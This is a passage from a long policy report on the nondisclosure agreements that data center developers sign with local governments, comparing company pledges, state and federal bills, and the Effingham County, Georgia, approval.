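The effect of open bidding also depends on how much the counties' benefits differ. If the project were worth $50 million to both, open bidding would push the incentives to about $50 million and leave the winner with almost no net benefit. If Baker could offer at most $30 million and Adams had cheaper power that saved the company $20 million, Adams could win with just over $10 million. But Adams would have to know both Baker's limit and the value of its own site, which the company may understand better than the county does.

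Finally, Adams may overestimate its own benefit. If the data center were worth only $25 million to Adams, paying $31 million would leave its residents $6 million worse off, even if every offer were public. Residents and outside experts might catch that mistake if they could see the terms before the vote.

### What researchers have measured

There is little direct evidence on how NDAs affect local deals. The closest research is on subsidies and disclosure more generally, and it gives both sides reason to be cautious.

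In *Bidding for Firms*, economist Cailin Slattery (2025) modeled competition between US states as an open auction in which companies went back and forth telling states about rival offers, much as in the second version of the hypothetical. Across about 400 deals from 2002 to 2017, states gave companies $40 billion in return for $13 billion in gains, according to her summary in *Microeconomic Insights*. Knowing a rival's offer therefore does not necessarily protect taxpayers, because governments may outbid each other.

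The study assumes that states know their rivals' offers, so it cannot show how much more they would pay without that knowledge. The average company in the study also promised 1,400 jobs, while Google and its developer promised 100 permanent jobs in Pine Island. Subsidies often do not decide where a company locates. Slattery (2022), an earlier version of the paper, noted that six places each offered Amazon more for its second headquarters than the two winners offered combined.

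Governments that know what their neighbors are offering could agree to stop bidding. Kansas and Missouri agreed to stop in the Kansas City area in 2019, after spending $350 million over 10 years for about 1,500 jobs, according to Texas McCombs' *Tax Giveaways Create More Jobs When Someone’s Watching*. Slattery expects such agreements to be hard to sustain because some states would lose most of the companies that subsidies had brought them.

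Lisa De Simone, Rebecca Lester and Aneesh Raghunandan studied 48,243 smaller state and local subsidies from 2008 to 2015, according to Texas McCombs. Subsidies produced more local jobs where the agency granting them had to report them to other state agencies. Laws requiring public disclosure had little or no effect. Some governments avoided those laws by switching to other kinds of incentives, and some posted outdated information.

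Calvin Thrall and Nathan Jensen, in *Does Transparency Improve Public Policy?*, examined whether an accounting standard that made local governments disclose more about their tax incentives led them to use fewer. Their 2022 presentation, *Tax Incentive Transparency*, reported no clear effect.

These findings suggest that publishing a subsidy does not by itself produce better deals. But the studies examined reporting rules for subsidies in general, not the effect of telling residents the terms of one large project before their council votes on it. None compares data center deals made with and without NDAs.

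Jensen and Thrall's *Who's afraid of sunlight?* (2019) found that companies in a Texas incentive program were more likely to fight records requests if they had renegotiated their deals to promise fewer jobs. The evidence comes from one program, but it suggests that companies sometimes use confidentiality to avoid embarrassment, not only to protect trade secrets.

### Where the two sides disagree

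Much of the dispute is about which facts a company may reasonably call trade secrets. A server layout or cooling design clearly can be a trade secret. The tax break a county offers is different because it is public money and the county's own proposal. Total water and power use is harder to classify because competitors might learn something from the figures, but residents share the water supply and electric grid. The company's name may be sensitive while the company is buying land, but much less so afterward.

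The two sides disagree less about when secrecy should end than their rhetoric suggests. Baumgartner, who defends NDAs, wrote that openness becomes essential once officials are considering public investment, incentives or infrastructure support. Companies commonly use NDAs while discussing those subjects, so his rule would end many agreements earlier than companies do now. In Pine Island, Google's name stayed secret even after the city issued a conditional use permit.

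The public benefit of secrecy is less clear. Cheaper land and a stronger bargaining position benefit the company. Residents benefit only if the project would otherwise have gone elsewhere and is worth more than the county gives up for it. A brief NDA during the site search could meet that test, especially in a county that badly needs tax revenue. Hiding the water demand or the tax break until after the vote is much harder to justify, because residents need those facts to judge whether the project is worth having.

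## Microsoft, Google and other companies: how their pledges compare

On March 18, 2026, Microsoft announced that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, according to Virginia Business' *Microsoft vows to end secret data center agreements with local governments*. That was more than six months before Amazon's pledge, and no other major technology company had made such a promise.

Microsoft also wrote in *Putting communities first* that it was identifying its active NDAs "globally" and contacting the local governments involved to end them. It said it had sometimes used NDAs early in a project to protect commercial information, deal with security concerns and comply with local permitting rules.

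In the same statement, Microsoft said it will still try to keep detailed designs and security plans out of public records where the law allows, though a local government may need them before it can issue a building permit. Ending an NDA will not automatically make existing records public, because Microsoft will handle questions about them case by case. The company also warned that it may not have every detail at the outset because it buys land before designing the buildings.

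Microsoft will also keep using NDAs when it buys land in private transactions, Rima Alaily, who leads its legal team for infrastructure, wrote on LinkedIn, according to GeekWire. A farmer who sells to Microsoft might therefore be unable to tell the neighbors, though a county planner who knew about the sale could. Alaily also wrote that NDAs would no longer be the "default mechanism" with local governments, which leaves more room for exceptions than the company's statement does.

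### What the Wisconsin agreements covered

Wisconsin Watch (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, looked at seven communities with major data center projects and found NDAs in four: Beaver Dam, Menomonie, Kenosha and Janesville. Only Kenosha's was with Microsoft. The town of Beloit later became the fifth Wisconsin community with an NDA, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Ends Secrecy Deals With Local Governments on Data Centers* (2026).

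Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000, kept its project quiet for more than a year. On December 1, 2023, a nonprofit that serves as the city's economic development arm signed an NDA with Balloonist LLC, a shell company. The nonprofit could not reveal even "the existence of the project", and the agreement did not mention Meta or a data center. In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. In November it created a special tax district to help fund the development. The agendas and minutes of both meetings left out the words "data center", although the tax district agreement included them.

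In February 2025, 14 months after the NDA, residents learned that a data center was possible. A news report named Meta as the likely company in April, and Meta confirmed it in December. When Meta wrote on Facebook that it was honored to have joined the community, a resident replied, "We would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline this." Trent Campbell, who leads the nonprofit, said that for months nobody had known whether the project would go ahead, and that the city had been as transparent as it could be.

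Menomonie also signed with Balloonist in February 2024. Two months later, its council changed a land-use ordinance so that "warehousing" included data centers. The city did not announce the $1.6 billion proposal until July 2025, so residents had little reason to think the new definition was more than a technical change. The mayor put the project on hold that September, and the council reversed the change in January 2026.

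Kenosha signed an NDA with Microsoft in May 2024. About six months later, news reports said the agreement was keeping the operator's name confidential. In December 2024 the city annexed 240 acres in the neighboring town of Paris that Microsoft turned out to have bought.

Janesville, by contrast, told residents about a possible data center before signing an NDA. It announced in July 2025 that developers had approached it, invited proposals, and signed the agreement two months later. The city then began negotiating with Viridian Acquisitions, a Colorado developer, over an $8 billion project.

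Microsoft's pledge could help only Kenosha. The company had signed no NDAs in Mount Pleasant, where it is building its largest Wisconsin campus, or in Caledonia, where it withdrew a proposal. Caledonia residents complained about secrecy even without an NDA. Microsoft's wording might not cover the agreement in Beaver Dam even if Meta adopted it, because a nonprofit signed that agreement instead of the city.

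### Whether Microsoft has ended its old agreements

The Kenosha agreement is the easiest test of Microsoft's promise to terminate existing NDAs. It was still in place the week after the announcement, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Local data center critics praise Microsoft’s pledge to stop using NDAs* (2026), and Microsoft did not respond to the newsroom's questions. The project's value was still undisclosed in July 2026, according to CROWE (2026), a University of Wisconsin research center. But Microsoft can withhold that figure without an NDA, so this is weak evidence that the agreement is still in force.

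Evidence from elsewhere is also inconclusive. WSB-TV obtained a Microsoft NDA in records from Georgia governments, but that does not prove the agreement is still in force. In October, Levy and Huamani (2026) described the companies' pledges in an Associated Press report, *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money*, but did not name a government that Microsoft had released from an NDA.

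In its statement, Microsoft did not give the number of active NDAs, set a deadline for ending them, or promise to publish a list. It may well have ended many of them, since a short letter would usually be enough. Without a list, though, Kenosha residents would have to ask the city whether its officials are free to talk.

### Google and Oracle

Google refused to match Microsoft's pledge at the Ohio hearing earlier in the year, but changed its position in October. 第一财经's *谷歌停止在数据中心项目中使用保密协议* (2026), a Chinese business news report, said on October 22 that Google would no longer require local officials to sign NDAs when it planned new data centers. A spokesperson confirmed the decision and pointed to a document on Google's website about its approach to building them.

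As reported, the promise applies to new projects and does not release officials who have already signed NDAs. Levy and Huamani wrote that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all stopped "requiring" officials to sign them. "Requiring" is the reporters' word, and it is weaker than Amazon's "no longer use", because a company that doesn't require an NDA could still accept one that a state agency offered.

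In Pine Island, Minnesota, the NDA was with a developer, Ryan Companies, but Google could enforce it. If Google's promise covers only agreements it signs itself, the same thing could happen again.

Records can also stay secret without an NDA. WSB-TV obtained an agreement between Google and a water and sewer authority in Douglas County, Georgia, but page after page was blacked out. Google's pledge would not by itself remove those redactions.

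Much less information is available about Oracle's pledge. *美国民主党盯上马斯克* (2026), a December report by the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, lists Oracle with Amazon and Google among the companies that stopped using NDAs with local governments after a congressional inquiry. The report gives neither the date nor the wording of Oracle's decision, so residents cannot tell whether the promise covers old agreements or the developers that build for Oracle. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, for example, Vantage Data Centers is building a $15 billion campus with Oracle and OpenAI. Wisconsin Watch reported that the city said it had signed no NDA, but that a judge found it had broken the state's open-records law by withholding attachments to emails about the project.

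### OpenAI and QTS

OpenAI made its pledge on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. The company said it would not use NDAs and would seek only "narrow protections" for security information, trade secrets, and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information", according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026).

Those categories may turn out to be broad. Google once persuaded Lenoir, North Carolina, to treat water and energy use as trade secrets. OpenAI could make a similar argument about a new campus, and a county that accepted it would withhold much of the same information as it would under an NDA.

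But OpenAI also promised to publish more about individual sites than Amazon did. It will release construction plans and noise projections before building starts, and say how many jobs it expects. For each site, it will publish its commitments in a "local compact", issue annual updates once construction is under way, and name a local contact for questions. Construction often starts long after a rezoning, though, so OpenAI could keep its promise and still leave residents without the plans when the council votes.

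QTS, a developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone, said in December that it no longer signs such NDAs with state and local governments, 华尔街见闻 reported. The change could matter where a developer is the only company a county deals with, but it does not release QTS from any promises to its own tenants.

QTS has also worked quietly with a local government that had not signed an NDA. Staff in DeForest, a suburb of Madison, Wisconsin, were planning a $12 billion QTS campus with the company and a utility by March 2025, seven months before the public announcement. In one email, the village's planner discussed when to seek approvals and acknowledged that it would be difficult to seek them without disclosing details of the project.

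In November the village president told a public meeting that board members had "just learned about this project in the last couple of weeks". But according to a trustee's email cited by Wisconsin Watch, the trustees had been offered individual meetings with the developer about 10 weeks earlier. The village dropped the project in January 2026. QTS's new policy would not have changed what officials in DeForest could say, since no agreement was stopping them from speaking.

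### What Meta has promised

Meta has not promised to end its NDAs. Lindsay Elin, its vice president of public policy, told Levy and Huamani in October that "we are reviewing our use of non-disclosure agreements". *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (Cooter, 2026) has a subheading that groups Meta with Google as companies that "say they will open up", but for Meta the article itself reports only the review.

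Meta had declined to comment on Microsoft's announcement in March and declined to match it in Ohio. A review could end with a full ban, a ban with a few exceptions or no change. Until Meta announces a result, its nondisclosure agreements with officials such as Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, stay in force under their existing terms, and it can still ask for new ones.

### The wording compared

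The table lists the terms that companies have published or journalists have reported. It omits Meta, which has made no pledge, and Oracle, whose terms are unknown. "Not addressed" means a company's published or reported terms do not mention the point.

| Company | Old agreements | Contractors and developers | Countries covered | Information still held back | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
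| Microsoft | Promises to end active NDAs | Not addressed; keeps NDAs for private land purchases | Worldwide | Trade secrets, designs and security controls | None offered |
| Amazon | No plan to revisit them; says most lapse when a project is public | Did not answer a question about contractors | Not addressed | No exceptions listed, but no duty to disclose project plans | None for NDAs; annual energy and water reports |
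| Google | Not addressed; pledge concerns new data centers | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Policy document on its website |
| OpenAI | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Security information, trade secrets, and proprietary or competitively sensitive information | Local compacts and annual updates |
| QTS | Not addressed | A developer itself; tenants' NDAs not addressed | United States implied by "state and local governments" | Not addressed | None offered |

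Microsoft's pledge has the strongest terms on existing agreements and geographic coverage. For example, Microsoft has promised to release an official who signed in 2024, while an official who signed with Amazon for a project that is still secret apparently has to wait until the project is announced.

Amazon's pledge is worded more broadly than Microsoft's. It covers "government agencies", which includes state agencies, while Microsoft promised to end NDAs with "local governments", which would not normally include them. The difference would matter in Louisiana, where the state's economic development agency handles many of the agreements.

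Microsoft and OpenAI list information they will still protect, but this does not make them more secretive than Amazon or Google. Any company can ask a county to withhold its trade secrets under a public-records exemption, and Amazon has not promised to give up that option. A stated exception at least lets a county attorney see what the company intends to protect and argue about whether a water forecast qualifies.

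The most important gap in the pledges is that none of the technology companies has clearly promised to stop its developers and consultants from asking officials for NDAs, or to let developers name it to the public. A county can learn and disclose who is behind a project only if the developer leaves officials free to speak, as QTS says it now does, and the tenant allows the developer to name it. Anita Verma-Lallian, who is developing data centers in Arizona, told Levy and Huamani that hiding a company behind code names and developers "raises people's suspicion as to what's truly happening".

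None of the five companies offers a strong way to check whether it is keeping its pledge. OpenAI's local compacts are the most useful, because residents could compare a published promise with what happens at a particular site. But a compact would not reveal an NDA that a developer had already signed with the county. Google's document makes its policy easier to quote but does not show whether Google is following it.

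OpenAI is also asking lawmakers to limit developers' use of NDAs, which would bind its competitors too. Microsoft opposed a Washington state bill that would have required more transparency from data centers, GeekWire reported. The bill would also have restricted data centers' environmental impact, so Microsoft may have opposed it for reasons other than transparency.

### How residents and local groups responded

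Open-government advocates generally welcomed Microsoft's decision. Bill Lueders, president of the Wisconsin Freedom of Information Council, told Wisconsin Public Radio that NDAs had worsened the backlash against developers and "blow[n] up in their faces". He also held local officials partly responsible and urged them to be more open whatever the companies did. Midwest Environmental Advocates, a Wisconsin group, gave qualified praise, noting that companies rarely make announcements about trust unless communities are already "pushing back pretty hard".

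People fighting particular projects were more skeptical. Sam Burleigh, who helped start a group to oppose a potential data center backed by Amazon in Montour County, Pennsylvania, called the company's commitments "propaganda" and told Levy and Huamani that it was looking for a way to "break through that resistance". He was criticizing the whole package, which included money for host communities as well as the end to NDAs. He is probably right that opposition prompted the package, but the promise to end NDAs is still worth something to an official who would otherwise have had to sign one.

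Kathryn Hoffman directs the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, which sued over Pine Island and has gone to court over another Google proposal. She told Levy and Huamani that she saw Google doing more public relations but not disclosing more of the critical details about its plans. Devi Thomas, who heads Google's community development work, said the company had done as much as it could to involve communities early. Residents can test these claims on Google's next proposal by comparing the date they learn its water and power demand with the date of the vote.

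Blaine Halverson, a leading opponent of the Menomonie project, told Wisconsin Watch that a company could give up NDAs and still be secretive. He wanted Microsoft to promise to communicate openly from the beginning and to be available to answer the public's questions. In its statement, Microsoft partly met this request by promising to try to share information when it is available, but it set no deadline for telling residents about a project.

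Local governments can also keep signing NDAs with companies that have not pledged to stop using them. Randy Meyer, the mayor of Sheboygan Falls and board president of the League of Wisconsin Municipalities, said local governments feel pressure to sign because they need new development to raise tax revenue. Clint Moses, a Republican state representative from Menomonie, said Wisconsin still needed his stalled bill to ban data center NDAs.

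## Laws, bills and a congressional inquiry on data center agreements

Moses's bill would bar local officials in Wisconsin from signing data center NDAs while keeping the legal protection for trade secrets, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). Amazon's pledge binds at most Amazon, while a statute that limits what local governments may sign also covers their dealings with Meta, which has made no such pledge, and with every other developer and consultant. A statute can also void forbidden agreements, which gives officials less reason to fear a lawsuit if they talk about a project. A company cannot undo the statute by changing its own policy, and if the law covers the whole state, a county can refuse an NDA without fear of losing the project to a neighboring county that signs one.

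### Pennsylvania's executive order

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed Executive Order 2026-05 on August 18, 2026. The order directs state agencies to require every data center that applies for a state permit to meet standards on matters such as energy costs, environmental protection and transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026). It also "prohibits the use of nondisclosure agreements for data center projects", and the governor's office listed no exceptions to this ban. The exemptions in the state's public-records law still apply because a governor cannot repeal a statute by executive order.

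The order clearly binds the agencies that Shapiro runs, and some of their officials had signed NDAs. Spotlight PA (2026) found through records requests that township, county and Shapiro administration officials had signed at least eight NDAs for data center projects. One company approached an elected official with an NDA, and the official learned only months later that the company was building a data center.

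It is much less clear that the order reaches townships and counties, which the governor does not run. State agencies could pressure them indirectly by refusing permits to developers that use NDAs, but the governor's office did not say whether they will. Many agreements could therefore stay in place. Local officials or staff had signed NDAs in nearly half of the municipalities hosting the state's most prominent data center proposals, according to Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *‘Out of the conversation’* (2026). That finding came from records requests that The Center Square, a news service, sent to the municipalities hosting nine proposals.

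The order also makes local decisions more important, because a data center now needs local approval before Pennsylvania will grant its state permits, as E&E News' *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* reported. The order is not a moratorium, as Meyer (2026) pointed out in *What Shapiro’s New Data Center Order Does — and Doesn’t — Force Developers*, so proposals will keep coming before township boards, some of which may have promised secrecy about them.

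State legislators are trying to pass a law that covers local governments. A bill from Representative Joe Ciresi, a Democrat, would amend the public-records law to forbid agencies from making data center deals that require them to keep information from the public, according to Brechner News (2026). KYW Newsradio's *Pa. bill would prohibit NDAs between data center developers and municipalities* reported that the state House passed it 171–31 and sent it to the Senate. Senator Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican, has a bill that covers both state and local governments. A Senate committee had approved it by October 1, according to *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* (2026), but the full Senate had not voted on it. Either bill would be more durable than the order, which a later governor could withdraw.

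### What other states have passed

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills to ban these agreements, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure by August 21, 2026, according to Amy Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). That measure was apparently the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026), which would prohibit state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that keep information about a potential or actual data center from the public. The governor could still veto it. The bill would apply only to data centers that use, or could use, at least 100 megawatts. The campus in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, is well above that threshold, but a county could still keep a smaller project secret.

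The law Florida enacted in May 2026 does not ban NDAs with state agencies, Sexton (2026) reported. An earlier version of the bill, the Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), would have barred government agencies from signing contracts that restricted them from telling the public about a potential data center. Any such contract would have been "against public policy" and "void and unenforceable".

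The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026) shortens the time that data center companies can have their plans kept confidential under state law. A company considering a site can ask an economic development agency in writing to keep its plans confidential, and the agency must do so for 12 months unless the information comes out sooner. Companies in other industries can ask for another 12 months, but under the act data center companies no longer can. If a data center company makes its request on March 1, 2027, the protection ends by March 1, 2028, even if the company is still deciding whether to build. An NDA could still discourage officials from speaking after that date, but it could not by itself keep the records secret.

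The same law makes it harder to hide water use. State water regulators cannot approve a water permit without a hearing if the data center needs 50 megawatts or more. If the company wants at least 100,000 gallons a day, its application must list all its water sources and the amounts. Residents could learn a project's water demand even if its end user was still secret. Under these rules, the air-cooled version of Project Blue in Arizona, which would use roughly 85,000 gallons a day, would need the hearing but not the list.

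Utah's failed bill had stronger enforcement. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 318* would have banned data center NDAs and let residents ask a district court to declare one void or block its enforcement. A government that signed one anyway would have had to post it online within 30 days and keep it there for at least five years. Officials who knowingly broke the law might not have posted the agreement, but a resident who heard about it would have had a way to force them to. The bill did not get out of the Senate Rules Committee before the session ended, according to the Better Utah Institute.

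Wyoming lawmakers quickly rejected a bill much broader than Pennsylvania's, Brechner News reported. In Minnesota, two Democrats and two Republicans held a joint news conference in April to revive a proposed ban on local officials' NDAs, according to Axios (2026), but Miller's count implies that it had not passed by August. The Oklahoma House voted 82–0 for a bill under which no public official "shall be required to sign" certain NDAs related to official duties, OK Energy Today's *State House supports bill to stop data center non-disclosure agreements* (2026) reported. The outlet wrote that the bill would prevent such agreements, but the quoted wording would still let an official sign voluntarily. Officials in Mason County, Kentucky, were not legally required to sign either, but they felt they had to if they wanted to know anything.

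### Bills in Congress

Representatives Tom Barrett (R-Michigan), Greg Landsman (D-Ohio) and Jamie Raskin (D-Maryland) introduced the No Secrets for Data Centers Act on September 24, 2026. The bill would prohibit government officials from using NDAs to conceal details of data center projects, according to Barrett's news release. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

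Barrett and Landsman had each proposed narrower bills. Landsman's *H.R. 8033* (2026), introduced in March, mostly concerns electricity costs. It would also stop courts from enforcing nondisclosure clauses against elected officials who agreed to them before a dispute arose, according to PolicyRisk's *No Harm Data Centers Act*. Barrett's *No Data Center NDAs Act* (2026) applies only to members of Congress. It would bar them from signing an NDA with a company or a state or local government as a condition of getting information about a data center. That would have ruled out an agreement like the one Louisiana congresswoman Julia Letlow signed with Meta's shell company. The bill went to the House Administration Committee on August 20, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10118* (2026).

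A federal ban on local officials' NDAs could face a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to give orders to state and local governments. Landsman's earlier approach may be safer from such a challenge, since it directs courts not to enforce certain contracts rather than restricting what a county may sign.

Two other House bills would require companies to disclose information about data centers. Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October. Operators of existing and proposed data centers would have to report who owns them, how much energy and water they use, and whether the owners have signed NDAs with public officials, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). A federal agency would publish the information, and companies that failed to report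 it could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would apply earlier in a project, requiring developers to reveal a proposed location at least 180 days before taking any definitive step toward building there and to pay for an independent analysis of the environmental effects, according to the Office of Congressman Carson.

None of these bills will be easy to pass. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reported in September that the House had overwhelmingly passed a measure that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the full cost of their electricity, but that critics of the industry had found no obvious next step.

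### Which designs would catch a contractor or a shell company

In Wharton County, Texas, officials signed an NDA with VisionFirst, a consultant that has worked with Amazon. A ban on governments signing such agreements would cover this one, because it would apply whether the other party was Amazon, a consultant or a shell company. This is the main advantage of Delaware's and Pennsylvania's bills over Amazon's pledge.

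But the ban has to define the government broadly. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a nonprofit that recruits businesses for the city signed the NDA for what became a Meta project. A law that mentions only agencies and municipalities might not cover such a nonprofit. The first revised version of Florida's bill, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 484* (2026), avoided this problem by counting private people and businesses "acting on behalf of" an agency as part of that agency. Utah's bill also covered a county's agents.

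Even a broad ban on NDAs with local governments does not cover an NDA between a developer and its tenant, or require a shell company to disclose its owner. If Wisconsin had passed such a ban in 2023, Beaver Dam's officials could have told residents that Balloonist LLC was interested in land there, but Balloonist would still not have had to mention Meta.

Florida ends confidentiality after a set time, and Pima County now ends it before a vote. Both rules permit some secrecy while a company looks for a site. But a deadline is useful only if officials know what they must disclose when it arrives. A company might also try to restart a time limit. Florida's 12 months run from the date of the request, and the amended provision does not address a second request for the same site from a different shell company.

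Rules that restrict who may sign NDAs leave larger gaps. Landsman's March bill would protect a county supervisor who had signed an NDA, but not a planner or a procurement director. In Pima County, the procurement director signed the NDA. Big Rapids Township in Michigan has a better rule of this kind. Its policy prohibits both employees and elected officials from signing NDAs on matters involving the public interest or taxpayer funding, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

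Only disclosure rules can reveal a company that officials have never heard of, and whether they do depends on their wording. Vindman's bill, as Edwards describes it, covers a facility's owners and their agreements. For Project Blue, that might have meant Beale Infrastructure and its investors. Amazon was a potential tenant, so the disclosure might have omitted both its name and its NDA with the county. To reveal tenants, a law would have to require disclosure of who will use the building. In *Public Disclosure Laws*, the AI Now Institute proposes prohibiting companies from using shell companies, subsidiaries or other third parties to provide information anonymously. That would deal with Balloonist, but it could not identify a tenant when a developer really is building without one.

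The power and water forecasts may matter more than the company's name to a resident deciding whether to support a rezoning. They aren't much use unless they come out before the vote, and a federal database that mostly describes running data centers would not provide them. The 180-day rule in the site selection bill is more promising because it starts before construction, but it would help only if a rezoning counted as a "definitive step."

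### The objections

Opponents mostly cite trade secrets and local control. WITF (2026) reported that when Pennsylvania legislators debated Ciresi's bill on June 30, several Republicans worried it would expose trade secrets. Emma Greenman, a Democratic sponsor of the Minnesota bill, said a ban would not upset the existing balance of laws on trade secrets and nonpublic information, according to Minnesota Women's Press' *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving*.

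Greenman's answer is mostly right. If a state bans NDAs but leaves its public-records exemptions alone, officials can still withhold a cooling design that qualifies as a trade secret. But a records exemption does not always stop an official from describing the design in conversation, and without an NDA the company has no contract to sue under. Legislators could address this by allowing NDAs for a short list of technical information that can never include the end user, incentives, power demand or water demand.

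Opponents in Pennsylvania also argued that NDAs are optional and that a ban would take a choice away from local governments, KYW Newsradio reported. A ban would remove that choice, but some local officials say they would rather not have it because companies use it to pressure them. A state could let counties opt out of a ban, but companies could then favor the counties that opted out.

Business groups have put up significant opposition to these bills, which Miller considers a main reason so few have passed. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, urges states to stop what it calls the industry's abuse of NDAs. Its report *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (2026) links the secrecy to the companies' knowledge that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers in their communities. There is some support for this in Mason County, where the head of the development authority feared that a public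 fight would drive the company away. But public opposition cannot be the whole explanation, since Google was using NDAs for data centers long before the centers became unpopular.

### Raskin's inquiry

Raskin, one of the sponsors of the September bill, is the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. On September 30, 2026, he announced an investigation of Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle and released letters to the companies. He demanded answers about NDAs that hide critical details of proposed data centers, including taxpayer-funded incentives and special exemptions from tax, environmental and zoning laws, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2026). He also objected that the agreements keep people from learning how much water and energy a project needs and whether it could raise their bills.

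Raskin could not force the companies to answer because his party was in the minority, and in the House normally only a committee's chairman or a majority of its members can issue a subpoena. A minority member can publish the questions and any replies, and draw attention to a company that does not respond.

In *Letters from Ranking Member Blumenthal to Public Utility Commissions* (2026), dated March 31, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked state regulators for documents about NDAs that restrict disclosure of data centers' energy use, water access and strain on infrastructure. The Office of Senator Blumenthal said he wrote to the regulators of all 50 states and urged them to give the public any NDAs that data center operators had requested or required. Regulators might be more willing than companies to hand over such documents, but Blumenthal was in the minority and could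 not compel them to do so on his own.

The main public responses to Raskin's letters have been the pledges by Amazon, Google and Oracle, and Meta's statement that it was reviewing its NDAs. The pledges cover future agreements and leave most of Raskin's questions unanswered, since they do not disclose which tax breaks or exemptions earlier agreements concealed.

In December, Raskin questioned Elon Musk's company SpaceX about NDAs that he said had kept residents of Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi, from learning about its data centers' energy use and pollution, according to Common Dreams' *After Pushing Other Tech Giants to Drop Data Center NDAs* (2026). He also wrote to the developer QTS, which made its own pledge that month.

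The Common Dreams headline credits Raskin with pushing the other companies to drop NDAs. The timing is consistent with that, since Amazon published its post two days after he released the letters and Google followed within about three weeks. Three of the four companies that received the first letters have now changed their policies.

But Amazon probably did not put together a five-year, $1 billion program in two days. It could have added the sentence about NDAs at the last minute or decided on it months earlier. It also had other reasons to act: Microsoft had made its pledge in March, Shapiro had issued his order in August, a Pennsylvania Senate committee had just approved a ban, and the midterm elections were a month away. OpenAI, which was not among the four companies Raskin first wrote to, made a similar pledge in November, so the wider pressure may have been enough to change a company's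 policy.

The letters may well have affected when Amazon made its announcement or how directly it addressed NDAs. Amazon could settle much of the question by publishing its reply to Raskin and the date it stopped using the agreements.

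## What changes in a local approval when officials are free to speak

County officials who begin talks with Amazon now should be able to mention them in public. How much residents learn depends on what the officials know at each stage of the project and whether they want to talk.

Effingham County, Georgia, is a useful case because some of the officials who knew about a data center there had signed an NDA and others had not. On July 21, 2026, the county's industrial development authority approved a $20 billion OpenAI campus on 1,400 acres near Rincon. The Current, a Georgia newsroom, pieced together the negotiations from interviews and 12 public-records requests in *Anatomy of a secret Coastal Georgia data center deal*, published by WABE. OpenAI did not promise to give up NDAs until November, so this approval took place under the old practice.

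### From the first meeting to the vote

When a company first calls, an NDA like Pima County's makes even the existence of the talks confidential. Without one, an economic development director can say that a data center company has asked about a particular site, but may still not know which other counties the company is considering or how serious it is.

In Effingham, the utility Georgia Power arranged the first meeting between OpenAI and the development authority on October 30, 2025. By early 2026, the authority's chief executive, Brandt Herndon, who had an NDA with OpenAI, was talking to the company several times a week. At a town hall on April 21, he said the agency was not actively considering a data center project, according to the Effingham Herald. Without an NDA, he would have been free to tell the audience about almost six months of talks, though not required to.

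While the company is securing land, an official who has not signed an NDA can name the buyer if the company has identified it to the county. The terms of a private land deal may still stay secret. OpenAI negotiated separately with Broe Real Estate, which controlled the Effingham site, and county officials were not privy to those talks.

The manager of a public water authority could say how many gallons a day a company has asked for, but electricity often comes from an investor-owned utility, which Amazon's pledge does not cover. Georgia Power and OpenAI sent a 100-page draft contract to state regulators six days before the Effingham vote. The contract's terms are not public, and the regulators can review it but not veto it. County officials had no part in those negotiations, so they probably could not have told residents what OpenAI would pay for power.

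Officials can reveal much more about incentives, because the government helps write the offer. Effingham agreed to charge OpenAI half the normal property tax rate on its buildings and equipment for 15 years, and Herndon's agency expects the payments to total about $870 million. The arrangement also keeps the campus off the county's list of taxable property, which protects a state grant for school systems with a small tax base. If officials had explained this in the spring, residents could have asked whether 50 percent was a good deal and whether the state would keep paying the grant to a county with a $20 billion data center.

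Residents could also have asked for written promises. Shortly before the vote, OpenAI raised its offer of community grants from $20 million to $80 million, according to a person familiar with the talks. The larger sum does not appear in the agreement the authority approved.

When a project comes to a vote, officials without NDAs can name the company on the agenda and explain the terms. Effingham's agenda listed "Project Gateway". The authority met two days earlier than usual, on a date that two people familiar with the planning said OpenAI had chosen. It emailed the notice to seven people three business days ahead, although The Current reported that Georgia law requires seven days' notice for regular meetings. The local weekly paper's next issue was due the day after the vote. Three OpenAI delegates attended, and nobody from the general public did. Herndon said all of his board's meetings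 are open, in keeping with state law.

### Officials who were free to speak and did not

OpenAI released Herndon from his NDA on July 13, eight days before the vote, but the public still did not find out before then. On July 20, county officials told the Effingham Herald that a deal was ready but demanded that the paper hold the news until the day after the meeting.

Other officials knew about the deal without having signed an NDA, including the school superintendent and some county commissioners. One of the commissioners, Roger Burdette, said he kept quiet because he did not want to scare OpenAI away. He later said he had not been prepared for the public backlash or the "misinformation" among residents.

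Effingham is the clearest evidence that ending NDAs may change little by itself. A commissioner who wants the project and fears that publicity will stop it has a reason to stay silent even without an NDA. Likewise, staff in DeForest, Wisconsin, worked quietly with QTS for months without one.

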